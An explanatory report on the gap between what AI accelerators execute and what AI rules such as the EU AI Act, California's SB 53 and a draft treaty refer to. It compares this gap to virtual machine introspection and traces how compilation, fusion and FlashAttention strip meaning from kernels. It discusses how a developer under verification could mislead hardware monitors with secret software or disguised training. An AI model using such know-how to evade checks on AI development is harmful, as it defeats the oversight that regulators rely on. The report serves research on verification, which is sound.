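# The semantic gap between accelerator kernels and the meaning of rules about AI models

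## What does an AI chip execute, and what do rules about AI refer to?

Modern AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that such models need. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input. During training, software runs the model on examples, measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the finished model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and engineers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers in a format that allows fractions.

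Governments have begun to write rules about these models, and some researchers want the chips to supply evidence of compliance. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) hope that hardware could one day report how much computation a developer used, on what data, with which training techniques and for which deployments, without exposing trade secrets. Such evidence is needed most between parties that do not trust each other, such as rival states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use two terms from computer security for these parties. The prover is the party whose computing is examined, and the verifier is the party that examines it.

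A chip's work is hard to relate to a rule's terms because the two are described in different vocabularies. Security researchers found a similar mismatch when they tried to monitor an operating system from the layer below it, and they call it a semantic gap. For AI, the size of the gap depends on what the chip executes and what the rule refers to.

### From a line of code to the arithmetic units

Developers mostly write models in a framework, a library such as PyTorch that provides common mathematical steps under readable names. For example, a chatbot's program might contain the line `y = linear(x, W)`, where `x` holds a text of 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that software splits text into), each represented by 4,096 numbers, and `W` is a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. The line multiplies the two arrays. Each number in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions,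 so the total is 2 × 2,048 × 4,096 × 4,096, or roughly 69 billion operations. A person can still understand the code at this stage. The file probably contains the model's name, and the programmer may have labelled the layer.

The framework turns the line into an operator, "linear", and records the shape, number format and location of each array. If the programmer turns on compilation, the framework gathers the operators from a longer stretch of the program into a compute graph, which lists them in order and shows which later steps use each result. By default, PyTorch skips the graph and passes each operator straight to a ready-made routine.

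A compiler turns the graph into a set of kernels and a plan for launching them. A kernel here is a routine compiled to machine code that runs on the accelerator, not an operating-system kernel. The compiler rearranges operators, merges some of them (a step called fusion), and decides how to split large arrays into pieces that fit the chip's small, fast memories. For matrix multiplication, it often picks a routine that the chip's maker has already compiled and tuned.

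The kernel for the example line might divide the result into 512 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers and give each tile to a separate group of threads, all running the same code. Its arguments are the memory addresses of `x`, `W` and `y`, and the sizes 2,048, 4,096 and 4,096. None of these arguments shows that `W` is part of a chatbot. Given other addresses, the same kernel would work for a protein or weather model whose arrays had the same dimensions.

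The driver, the software on the host computer that manages the accelerator, then loads the kernel's code into the accelerator's memory and places a launch command in a queue. The command gives the locations of the code and its arguments, and the number of thread groups. On the chip, firmware (low-level code that runs on the chip's own small processors) and fixed circuitry take the command from the queue and distribute the 512 groups among the cores. Manufacturers divide this work between firmware and circuitry differently. Firmware usually also handles start-up, power and errors.

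The arithmetic units are at the lowest level. One matrix instruction on Nvidia's chips multiplies a 16-by-16 block of numbers by a 16-by-8 block and adds the product to a running sum, for a total of 4,096 operations. The single line of Python becomes about 17 million of these instructions. At its peak rate of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, an Nvidia H100 could finish them in about 70 microseconds.

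An accelerator receives code, addresses and sizes, and no instruction contains the name of a model or a task. Kernels usually have names, but these tend to describe the arithmetic, such as the tile size or number format, and a programmer can rename a kernel without affecting the result. The human-readable text remains on the host computer, in the prover's source files.

### The wording of the rules

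Three US states and the European Union have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models, as Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The EU and California both set a threshold for training computation. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act as of July 2026, a model with "high impact capabilities" belongs to a class with extra duties. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" passes 10^25 floating-point operations, or about 146 trillion repetitions of the example line. A single H100 running at its peak would need 320 years to perform that many operations, so developers spread such training over thousands of chips. A model also enters the class if benchmarks show high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it.

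California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A foundation model has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July 2026, would apply the same threshold and nearly the same definition nationwide.

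California's legislators foresaw that outsiders might struggle to apply these terms. They require the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, one consideration in that review is the "external verifiability of determining whether a person or foundation model is covered".

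A stricter kind of rule would cap training but let people keep using existing models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, though they concede that the political will for it is missing. Article IV would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. They define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which are chiefly its weights. Inference on existing models would remain lawful in monitored data centres, so Article VII would let inspectors restrict how chips operate "in order to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training".

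Other rules concern training data. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since November 1, 2025, applies to generative AI services for the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Providers must sample each data source before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the collected content contains "illegal and unhealthy information", data from that source "shall not be used as training data". A source can be a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset, and the forbidden content falls mainly under 29 listed types of risk. Providers may check their samples by hand, by keyword or with a classification model, and each method requires access to the content. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the competition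 among Chinese developers.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening earlier, when a developer obtains the data. It sorts pathogen data into five tiers. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, while the highest covers data likely to teach a model about virus variants more dangerous than the known wild types. The proposal restricts access to newly created data but does not restrict training, except that when a model trains on high-hazard content inside a secure research environment, its raw weights should not leave that environment.

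Their case for regulating data rests on evidence that data shapes what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) from its training data, and the model predicted the fitness of human viruses poorly. Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned it on human-infecting viruses, and its predictions improved. The accelerator can run the same instructions in both kinds of training, because a viral genome and a yeast genome are both strings over four letters, and software can cut both into arrays of the same shape.

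Finally, some rules call for a safety evaluation. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish summaries of its "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" before or when it deploys a new frontier model. These risks include a model's expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The developer chooses the tests and must describe its approach in a public framework. The House bill would add a yearly independent audit of whether the developer follows that framework. The Chinese standard goes further by requiring that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs be free of 31 types of risk.

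An evaluation is useful only if the evaluators tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list confirming this as one of the main difficulties, and suggest showing that the evaluated code and weights are the same as those in training or deployment.

### A ladder of description

One can truthfully describe the same activity at several levels between the arithmetic units and these legal texts. The table shows the chatbot's line of code at each level, from lowest to highest.

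| Rung | The example on this rung | Rules in these terms |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Multiply a 16-by-16 block by a 16-by-8 block and add the product to a running sum | None, though the compute thresholds take their unit from here |
| Kernel | Multiply two arrays of given sizes at given addresses | None |
| Operator | "Linear" | None |
| Compute graph | All the operators that turn a text into a prediction of the next token, in order | None |
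| Model | That graph with one particular set of weights | SB 53's risk assessments; the 90 percent pass rate in CSET's translation |
| Training run | The months of computing that produced those weights from particular data | The thresholds of the EU and California; the cap of Scher and colleagues; China's rule on data sources |
| Purpose | Answering a customer's question, or helping to design a weapon | The harms that SB 53 lists as catastrophic risks |

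The accelerator executes instructions, which the driver supplies in kernels. The rules refer to models and the levels above them. Operators and compute graphs, the levels at which AI engineers do much of their thinking, hardly appear in the legal texts.

Even the term "AI model" is not used consistently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) distinguishes an AI model, a neural structure produced by machine learning, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other software to do a specific task. GPT-4o is a model under these definitions, and ChatGPT running GPT-4o is a system. SB 53 blurs the distinction because its definition of an "artificial intelligence model" starts with the words "an engineered or machine-based system". A verifier who wanted to apply the law starting from what a chip executes would need to know whether to look for a model or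 a system.

Compute thresholds are measured in operations, which are what an accelerator performs, but choosing which operations to count requires a much higher-level description of the work. The European rule concerns the computation used to train one particular model. Somebody has to separate the operations that belong to that model's training from everything else the chips did, and add them up across thousands of devices and several months. (Which activities count as training is a separate dispute.)

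One response is to restate a rule at a lower level of abstraction. Scher and colleagues do this when they allow inspectors to limit the bandwidth between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more communication between chips than inference does, so slow cables would make large-scale training impractical but still allow inference. Inspectors can measure bandwidth without knowing anything about the model. However, a bandwidth limit can substitute for a rule about training only while training needs much more communication than inference.

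Baker and colleagues restate a range of possible rules as measurable properties of models, data and code, which are more concrete than the original rules but still much more abstract than kernels. For example, a limit on military models, which is a rule about purpose, might become a limit on training with weapons data. They see much of verification as establishing which models, data and code a developer really used, so that someone can test them. They leave open whether rules in this form would achieve what the policymakers wanted.

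The draft treaty sets a lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is lawful, subject to approval and monitoring, if it starts from fresh random weights, but it is a violation if it starts from the weights of one of these older models. The kernels, array sizes and number of operations can be identical in both cases, so whether the run is lawful depends on where its initial weights came from.

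## What is the semantic gap in virtual machine introspection, and does the chip's case match it?

Security researchers adopted the term "semantic gap" in work on virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, and a hypervisor is the program that runs several of them on one physical machine. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, called the guest, and its own applications. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines so that many customers can share hardware without access to each other's data.

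The hypervisor is an attractive place for a security monitor. An intruder who takes control of an operating system can switch off the virus scanner inside it, but the hypervisor runs beneath the operating system and is a smaller target. In their 2014 survey *SoK*, Jain, Baig and colleagues counted half a million lines of code in the Xen hypervisor and 12 million in the Linux operating-system kernel. They found 24 publicly reported vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in Linux from 2006 to early 2014.

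In 2001, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan proposed moving ordinary operating systems into virtual machines and running security services underneath them. They saw two obstacles, the loss of speed and the semantic gap. An example of the gap is that a service that checks the integrity of files has to know how the operating system arranges files on the disk, because the virtual disk holds only blocks of data. The researchers suspected that translating such data would be especially hard, and perhaps impossible, if an intruder modified the operating system.

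Two years later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum named the approach virtual machine introspection (VMI) in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. They wanted to avoid having to choose between a monitor inside the computer, which has a good view but is easy to attack, and one on the network, which is safer but has access only to traffic. Their prototype, Livewire, could check that nobody had tampered with a running login service. The hypervisor could supply any page of memory, but a component called the OS interface library had to work out which pages held the service's code and which parts of the code were on disk at the time. This translation depended on the guest's operating system, so each operating system needed its own library.

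Some of Livewire's checks needed no translation. One kept the virtual network card out of the mode in which it picks up other machines' traffic. That mode is a hardware setting, so the hypervisor could enforce the rule without knowledge of the guest. The draft treaty's limit on bandwidth between chips has the same advantage.

### Listing the running processes from outside

A Linux user can list the running programs, or processes, by typing `ps`, which gets the list from the operating-system kernel. A hypervisor that doesn't rely on the guest can't request this list. It can instead pause the guest and read the small set of numbers in the processor's registers and the billions of unlabelled bytes in the guest's physical memory.

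The list is somewhere in those bytes because Linux itself uses it. Linux keeps a record, the `task_struct`, for every process. In version 3.10 this record has more than 50 fields, including the process's number, its name and a pointer to the next record. To read the list from outside, a programmer needs to know where one record is, how far each field is from the start of the record, and how to follow the pointers.

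The pointers are virtual addresses, which do not directly give a location in physical memory. The processor translates them using page tables, which are also in memory. On Intel-compatible processors, the cr3 register holds the physical address of the first table.

*RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) carries out the whole procedure on a simulated Arm processor. Its monitor gets the location of the first page table and the virtual address of the current process's record from the guest's saved registers. It translates this address through four levels of tables, reading memory once at each level. It then adds the known distances to find the process's number and name, and follows the pointer to the next record, until it returns to the record it started from. For 50 processes, this took about 1.2 million processor cycles.

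Qu and colleagues obtained the distances from the compiled file of the guest's operating-system kernel. Nothing in memory marks the distances. If a new version of Linux inserts a field ahead of the name, a monitor with the old distances will read the wrong bytes and report them as the name.

A copy of the memory without the registers is much harder to use. Copilot, a monitor from 2004, was a card plugged into the machine that copied memory without help from the processor, so it had no access to the cr3 register. Jain and colleagues conclude that without cr3, an analyst cannot reliably map virtual addresses to physical ones. The analyst may find a pointer in the copy without being able to tell which of the copied bytes it refers to. A later system, HyperCheck, therefore saved cr3 along with the memory.

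Analysis is sometimes possible without the missing register, though. Copilot could still check the Linux kernel's code because Linux kept it at predictable locations, as Bauman, Ayoade and Lin explain in *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring* (2015). An analyst can also search the copy for the first page table. Fu and Lin pointed out in *Space Traveling across VM* (2012) that this table is recognisable because each entry is either empty or points to a second table with a similar pattern.

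### What each solution takes on trust

Process records are one type of data structure among many. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 data structures of 231 types in the core of one running Linux system. They group the methods for interpreting such structures into families and describe the assumptions about the guest that each family relies on.

The simplest method is for an expert to write the layout of each structure by hand. Bauman and colleagues reviewed 64 monitoring systems published between 2003 and 2014 and found that 33 relied on manual knowledge of this kind. The layouts are hard to keep up to date because a new version of Linux appears every two or three months and even a different compiler can rearrange a structure. The method also assumes that the guest is running the version the expert studied and is not actively malicious.

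Other tools learn the layouts automatically, either from the operating system's source code or by observing a clean copy as it runs. They assume that the monitored system will behave like the clean one. Some researchers have tried to depend less on this assumption by altering the fields of a structure and noting which changes crashed the system. A field that must hold a certain kind of value for the system to keep running is a good identifying mark, because an intruder cannot safely change it.

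A monitor can also place its own code inside the guest to report back. The hypervisor can protect this code from tampering, but the code usually relies on the guest's operating-system kernel to run it and to supply accurate information.

Another approach runs the operating system's own code outside the guest. *Virtuoso* (Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues, 2011) starts with a clean system and a small program that makes an ordinary request, such as for a list of processes. It records every instruction the system executes to answer the request, keeps the relevant ones and turns them into a new program that reads another machine's memory. The researchers made six tools for each of three operating systems, including Haiku, which they chose partly because they did not know how it worked inside. Virtuoso needed minutes of computation, whereas a security company had once spent 60 hours working out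 a single part of Windows Vista. However, a recording covers only what the system did that time, so a Windows process lister built from one recording was unreliable, while one built from twelve was fairly reliable.

Fu and Lin's system, VMST, runs a complete, clean copy of the operating system in a second virtual machine. When somebody runs `ps` there, VMST redirects the relevant memory reads to the monitored guest, so the unmodified tool lists the guest's processes. Fu and Lin tested VMST with 15 common utilities and 20 versions of the Linux kernel. Like Virtuoso, VMST works only if the guest arranges its data the same way as the clean copy.

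Jain and colleagues report a slowdown of between 9.3 and 500 times for VMST, but the two figures measure different things. The lower figure is the average for ordinary inspection tools. The higher figure comes from two small modules that run inside the operating-system kernel and normally finish almost instantly. Fu and Lin call the higher figure an overestimate, and one of the modules still took only 0.06 seconds. In both cases, the overhead slows the inspection tool, not the guest's own programs.

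Patagonix, which Jain and colleagues also describe, identifies programs without interpreting the operating system's data structures. The hypervisor marks memory pages as non-executable, so the processor stops when the guest first tries to run code from one. Patagonix then compares the page with a database of approved programs. This method assumes that an administrator can judge in advance which programs and drivers are safe.

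Most monitors check memory only periodically, because one search can take from tens of milliseconds to several minutes. One system kept its overhead at 1 percent by scanning for 50 milliseconds every five seconds. Intercepting every write to memory would catch short-lived changes that these scans miss, but Jain and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive.

### The weak gap and the strong gap

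People usually monitor a guest from outside because somebody may have compromised it. Jain and colleagues found that all the existing solutions nevertheless assumed, often implicitly, that the guest's operating system was benign. They argue that researchers had been using one term for two different problems.

The weak semantic gap is the engineering task of building tools that can interpret an honest guest. Jain and colleagues regard it as largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the task of interpreting a guest whose operating system may be built to mislead, which they call "an open security problem". A solution to the strong gap would have to work even if the guest behaved dishonestly while the tools were learning from it, and would have to check any conclusions drawn from the guest's source code against the running system.

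An intruder who controls the operating system can mislead a monitor by changing the code, data or layouts it relies on, or by acting only between scans. Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledged in 2003 that a modified guest could give Livewire a false picture. They expected the checks that made the fewest assumptions to keep working, such as searches for known malicious code and controls on access to devices.

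Jain and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions in the guest's behaviour. For instance, the monitor Lycosid compared the page-table address in the processor's cr3 register with the addresses in the guest's process records. A mismatch could reveal a hidden process even if the monitor had no other information about it.

They also suggest no longer requiring an unmodified guest. Operating system makers had already accepted small changes that helped their products run faster in virtual machines, a practice called paravirtualization. By analogy, in "paraverification" the observed system supplies evidence about its own actions, in a form that the hypervisor can check with little overhead and without trusting that system.

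The idea comes from InkTag, a system that lets a trusted application run safely on an untrusted operating system. Suppose the application asks the operating system to make a file available in its memory. It also reports this request to the hypervisor. The operating system changes the page tables and tells the hypervisor which request the change is for. The hypervisor then checks that the change affects the right region of memory, that the register values on return to the application are sensible, and that the contents match stored hashes of the file. (A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes.)

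These checks add little overhead because the hypervisor compares a specific page-table change with a specific request, and does not have to work out the change's purpose from the bytes. However, the request comes from an application that the hypervisor trusts, and a monitor looking for intruders usually has no such source. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but still think that making an untrusted operating system help with its own inspection could be fruitful if the techniques are simple enough to adopt.

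### Developments since 2014

The term is still in use. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes the gap as the hypervisor's inability to work out the meaning of what happens inside a virtual machine from the information it can obtain. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) calls VMI the "classic" case and discusses related cases, such as one program treating an input as text while another runs it as a command.

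Machine learning has reduced some of the manual work. Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer (2025), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis*, trained classifiers to find data structures in raw memory, mainly the memory of OpenSSH, a common program for secure remote login. All their methods scored above 80 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missed structures and false detections. The training and test data came from known software, so this is progress on the weak gap.

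AMD, Intel and Arm have designed confidential virtual machines, whose memory even the cloud company cannot read. This protects customers from a dishonest cloud company, but it also prevents any monitor in the hypervisor from reading that memory. *00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) therefore puts the monitor inside the virtual machine, at a hardware privilege level above that of the guest's operating system. Qu and colleagues instead put theirs in the trusted firmware that manages confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. In one mode, this firmware sets the scanning times itself and hides them from the hypervisor, so that a dishonest cloud company cannot warn an intruder.

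Qu and colleagues claim more than their evidence supports when they say that their results remain trustworthy even if an intruder fully controls the guest's operating-system kernel. Their monitor locates the kernel from a register that, they argue, guest software cannot forge, which removes one opportunity for deception. But the monitor still takes the layout of the process records from a known build of the kernel and assumes that the running kernel uses the same layout. By Jain and colleagues' standard, that leaves the strong gap open. They tested the method on one rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity) in a simulator, since no commercial processor had the necessary Arm features.

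### Mapping the problem onto accelerators

For an accelerator, the weak gap would be the task of identifying operators, models and training runs from an honest prover's kernels. The strong gap would be the same task when the prover may have designed its software to mislead. The table compares the two settings.

| Virtual machine introspection | Accelerator | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and pages of memory | Launch commands, kernel code, arguments and arrays in the accelerator's memory | Good |
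| Page tables, which give the location of data | The accelerator's own address translation | Good |
| The layout of a process record | The shape, number format and role of each array | Partial: a kernel needs the sizes, but not the role |
| A clean copy of Linux or Windows | Public frameworks and the chip maker's libraries | Partial: the prover may use its own software |
| A list of running processes | Models, training runs and purposes | Poor: the accelerator needs no record of them |
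| An intruder in somebody else's system | A prover in its own data centre | Poor |

The table omits the hypervisor because its counterpart depends on the design. Firmware, the driver, the silicon or a separate device could do the interpreting.

An honest accelerator workload should be easier to interpret than an operating system. Operating systems respond to unpredictable events, and their data structures are briefly inconsistent during updates, so a badly timed scan can raise a false alarm. Arithmetic on large arrays, or tensors, is more regular. A model applies a small set of operators in a mostly predictable order, and may repeat the same kind of layer dozens of times. A kernel's output is complete when the kernel finishes, so that is a good time for a monitor to inspect it.

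Launch commands also offer a convenient level of detail. Bauman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hypervisor. One lets the guest run directly on the processor and regains control only at certain events, such as interrupts. The other emulates every instruction, which gives a continuous view but is much slower. The corresponding choice on an accelerator is between recording launches and recording instructions. The chatbot's line of code would produce one entry if launches were recorded, or about 17 million if matrix instructions were.

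Stopping the accelerator to inspect each kernel could slow it substantially, even if the monitor acted only at launches. A single command to Qu and colleagues' monitor took about 500 microseconds in the simulator, roughly seven times as long as an H100 at its peak would need for the example line. Timing on real hardware may differ, but if a monitor paused the chip for that long at every launch, the chip would spend most of its time paused. A practical monitor would probably have to record launches while the accelerator kept running, or inspect only a sample.

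Sampling is better for detecting large training runs than for detecting intruders. In the five seconds between the scans described above, an H100 could run the example line about 70,000 times, so a single small computation could easily escape notice. But a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty, would occupy 1,000 H100s for about 12 days even at their peak rate. Each chip would undergo about 200,000 scans in that time, and a prover that could not predict them would struggle to hide the training from all of them.

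Jain and colleagues warn that one snapshot cannot capture a property that spans several operations. The total computation used to produce a model is such a property, so a verifier would have to connect many observations to apply a compute threshold.

A more basic difference is that an accelerator can run without any record of the facts on which many rules depend, such as the origin of the initial weights. An operating system cannot work without its process records, so a monitor can expect to find them in some form. An accelerator likewise cannot multiply two arrays without their sizes and locations, so a verifier can expect to find those. But better knowledge of data structures will not recover facts that were never stored. Some of the missing facts may be on the host computer, where ordinary VMI could read them, but the prover also controls that computer and can label things however it likes.

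The verifier may also lack a clean copy of the software that it can trust. A security company can install Linux or Windows and study it, and the developers of those systems are not normally the suspects. A verifier can likewise study PyTorch or the chip maker's matrix multiplication routines, and may recognise them when an honest prover uses them. But a large AI developer can write its own compiler and kernels and keep them secret. If the prover supplied a copy, what the verifier learned from it would apply only if the prover ran the same software when nobody was checking. A list of approved kernels would avoid some of this difficulty, but would not show what the prover used them for.

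The prover is also in a stronger position than the intruder in most VMI research. An intruder usually arrives after the system has started in a clean state, and has to keep it working for legitimate users. A prover chooses all the software from the start and has physical access to the machine. Qu and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the processor from their analysis. Schwarz and Rossow exclude cooperation between an attacker inside the virtual machine and the company that runs the platform. A prover with its own data centre is effectively both the attacker and the company, so the case Schwarz and Rossow exclude is the normal one in verification.

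The prover is constrained in one way, because the arithmetic in a disguised training run must still produce a useful model at an acceptable cost. Similarly, an intruder cannot change certain fields without crashing the system. The prover's limit is less sharp, though, because a disguised workload might only run more slowly. Experiments on operating systems cannot show how much slowdown a prover would accept, because that depends on what it stands to gain.

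VMI findings also usually go to a friendly party. Qu and colleagues encrypt their results so that only the owner of the virtual machine can read them. In verification between rivals, the findings may go to the party from which the prover most wants to hide its methods. Jain and colleagues noticed a milder form of this problem in Patagonix, which revealed what a customer was running by looking up programs in an outside database. A monitor that could fully reconstruct a developer's model from its kernels might expose the trade secrets that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues hope to protect.

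Paraverification could avoid some of this reconstruction by having the prover's software report which operation each kernel performs, along with evidence that takes little compute to check. In InkTag, though, a trusted application gives the hypervisor a description of what the operating system is supposed to do. An accelerator in the prover's data centre has no such trusted application, so the prover would have to declare the meaning of its own workload.

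## What is lost when a model is compiled into kernels?

How much a prover would have to declare depends on how much meaning compilation removes. Each step between the Python file and the chip removes something different, and one block of a language model is enough to show what is lost.

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of dozens of nearly identical blocks. The first half of a block, attention, lets each token draw on information from other tokens. The second half processes each token separately. A linear layer widens the token's list of numbers, an activation function adjusts each number individually, and another linear layer narrows the list again. In Python, the second half might look like this:

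```python
h = norm(x)
y = silu(linear(h, W_up))
if self.training:
    y = dropout(y)
x = x + linear(y, W_down)
```

The `norm` function rescales the numbers to a steady range, and `silu` is a common activation function. `dropout` sets some numbers to zero at random, which some developers do during training so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one number.

Suppose `x` holds 8,192 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, and `W_up` widens each token to 16,384 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, `x` takes up 67 MB, `W_up` 134 MB and the widened result 268 MB. The widening alone requires about 1.1 trillion operations, which take 1.1 milliseconds on an H100 at its peak rate.

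### From Python to primitive operators

The first step is graph capture. PyTorch's capture tool, TorchDynamo, goes through the program's instructions and records the operators on the path that this run takes. It resolves most of the surrounding Python in advance. If `self.training` is off, the graph contains no `dropout` and no `if`, so a reader of the graph can't tell that the code had a training mode. If a loop runs through 32 blocks, the graph usually contains 32 copies of the operators and no loop. Comments and class names disappear too, because they play no part in the computation.

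TorchDynamo stores its assumptions as guards, for example that `self.training` is off and that each token has 4,096 numbers. PyTorch checks the guards before it reuses a graph, and captures a new graph if they fail. *Trident* (2026) calls a graph and its guards a "specialization". One Python file can produce several specializations, each with its own kernels. A reader could learn a good deal about the original program from the guards, but they stay on the host computer.

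Next, the compiler decomposes the captured operators into simpler ones. For instance, PyTorch replaces a base-2 logarithm with a natural logarithm and a multiplication by 1.4427. The activation function silu(x) equals x / (1 + e^(−x)), so a compiler can express it as a negation, an exponential, an addition and a division. These operators no longer carry the name "silu", though anyone who knows the formula can still recognise it. In a training run, this stage also adds the operators that calculate how each weight should change.

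TorchInductor, PyTorch's default compiler, then rewrites the simple operators as loops that load numbers, calculate and store the results. *Optimus* (2026) describes this loop-level form as the place where the compiler decides what to fuse. By now the weights may have names like `arg0_1`. The sizes, number formats and order of calculations remain, because the compiler needs them to produce a correct program.

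### Fusion and the arrays that never reach memory

Without fusion, one kernel multiplies `h` by `W_up` and writes the 268 MB result to the accelerator's main memory. A second kernel reads it back, applies `silu` and writes another 268 MB. A fused kernel applies `silu` to each tile of the result while the tile is still on the chip, and writes only the final values. This saves one write and one read of 268 MB, which together would take about 160 microseconds at the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. That is substantial compared with the 1.1 milliseconds that the multiplication takes.

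The benefit of fusion depends on the size of the model. *Tile-Level Activation Overlap for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) compares fused kernels with PyTorch's usual sequence of two multiplications and a separate activation. For layers from a 0.5-billion-weight model with 256 rows of input, the better fused kernel was 2.47 times as fast. For a 72-billion-weight model with 4,096 rows, fusion made almost no difference, because the multiplications took so long that memory traffic had little effect on the total time. A compiler may therefore reasonably fuse the same operators in one model and leave them separate in another.

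Fusion removes the boundary between operators from the launch record and eliminates the intermediate array from memory. The activation function still exists as a few instructions at the end of the multiplication kernel, so an observer would have to read the machine code to find it. Fusion can also cross block boundaries. Developers often combine the addition that ends one block and the normalization that starts the next into one kernel, so no launch marks the end of the first block.

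Attention loses a much larger array. It has several heads, which are copies of the same calculation with different weights. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, write the calculation for one head in three steps:

- S = QKᵀ / √d
- P = softmax(S)
- O = PV

Q, K and V (the queries, keys and values) each have one row per token and d columns, typically 128. Each entry of S is a score for how relevant one token is to another. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output O is a weighted average of the values. For 8,192 tokens, S has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and takes up 134 MB per head. A block of width 4,096 would have 32 such heads, so its scores would take up 4.3 GB.

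FlashAttention, a hand-written kernel that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing S. It takes a group of queries and works through the keys and values a tile at a time. For each row it keeps only the largest score so far (m), a running sum (ℓ) and a partial output (o). When a new tile supplies scores s_j and values v_j, the kernel updates all three:

- m′ = max(m, all s_j)
- ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)
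- o′ = e^(m − m′) o + Σ e^(s_j − m′) v_j

The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the earlier totals whenever a larger score appears. After the last tile, o divided by ℓ is the correct output, apart from rounding. The kernel discards each tile of scores immediately after using it.

With tiles of 128 by 128, one head's score matrix S exists only as 4,096 short-lived pieces in the chip's internal memories. S is never written to main memory, so a monitor that read main memory when the kernel finished would find only Q, K, V and O, at about 2 MB each per head.

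Even the arithmetic inside the kernel changes from version to version. FlashAttention-2 spread the work differently across the chip, and FlashAttention-3 adapted the kernel to the H100. Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 for Nvidia's B200. Each of that chip's cores can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle but only 16 exponentials, so they calculate some of the exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic units. After rounding to 16 bits, a third-degree polynomial is almost exactly as accurate as the dedicated hardware. An observer who tried to recognise softmax by counting exponential instructions would miss the exponentials calculated this way.

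*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) changed the method again. For attention without a mask, its kernels subtract a fixed number from the scores instead of the running maximum, so they need no correction factor. They were 7.3 percent faster on average than FlashAttention-4 across 24 test cases. All these kernels implement the operator that a PyTorch user calls "attention", but a rule that recognises one of them might not recognise another.

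### Choosing, tuning and compiling the kernels

Once the compiler has decided which operators to fuse, it needs a kernel for each group. According to *PyGraph* (2025), TorchInductor either generates a kernel in Triton, a Python-like language for accelerator code, or calls a ready-made routine from a library such as Nvidia's cuBLAS. Either method could handle the multiplication by `W_up`.

The choice of kernel often depends on the amount of data. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) follows one type of multiplication through llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. On Apple's graphics chips, llama.cpp multiplies an expert's weights with a matrix-matrix kernel if there are at least 32 rows of input, and with a matrix-vector kernel if there are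 fewer. The operator and weights are the same in both cases, so an observer who knows which kernel ran learns more about how busy the server is than about the model.

Autotuning adds another source of variation. PyTorch's *TorchInductor GPU Profiling* (2023) explains that TorchInductor can run several configurations of a kernel, for example with different tile sizes, and keep the fastest. Because timings fluctuate, two identical machines could end up with different kernels for the same layer.

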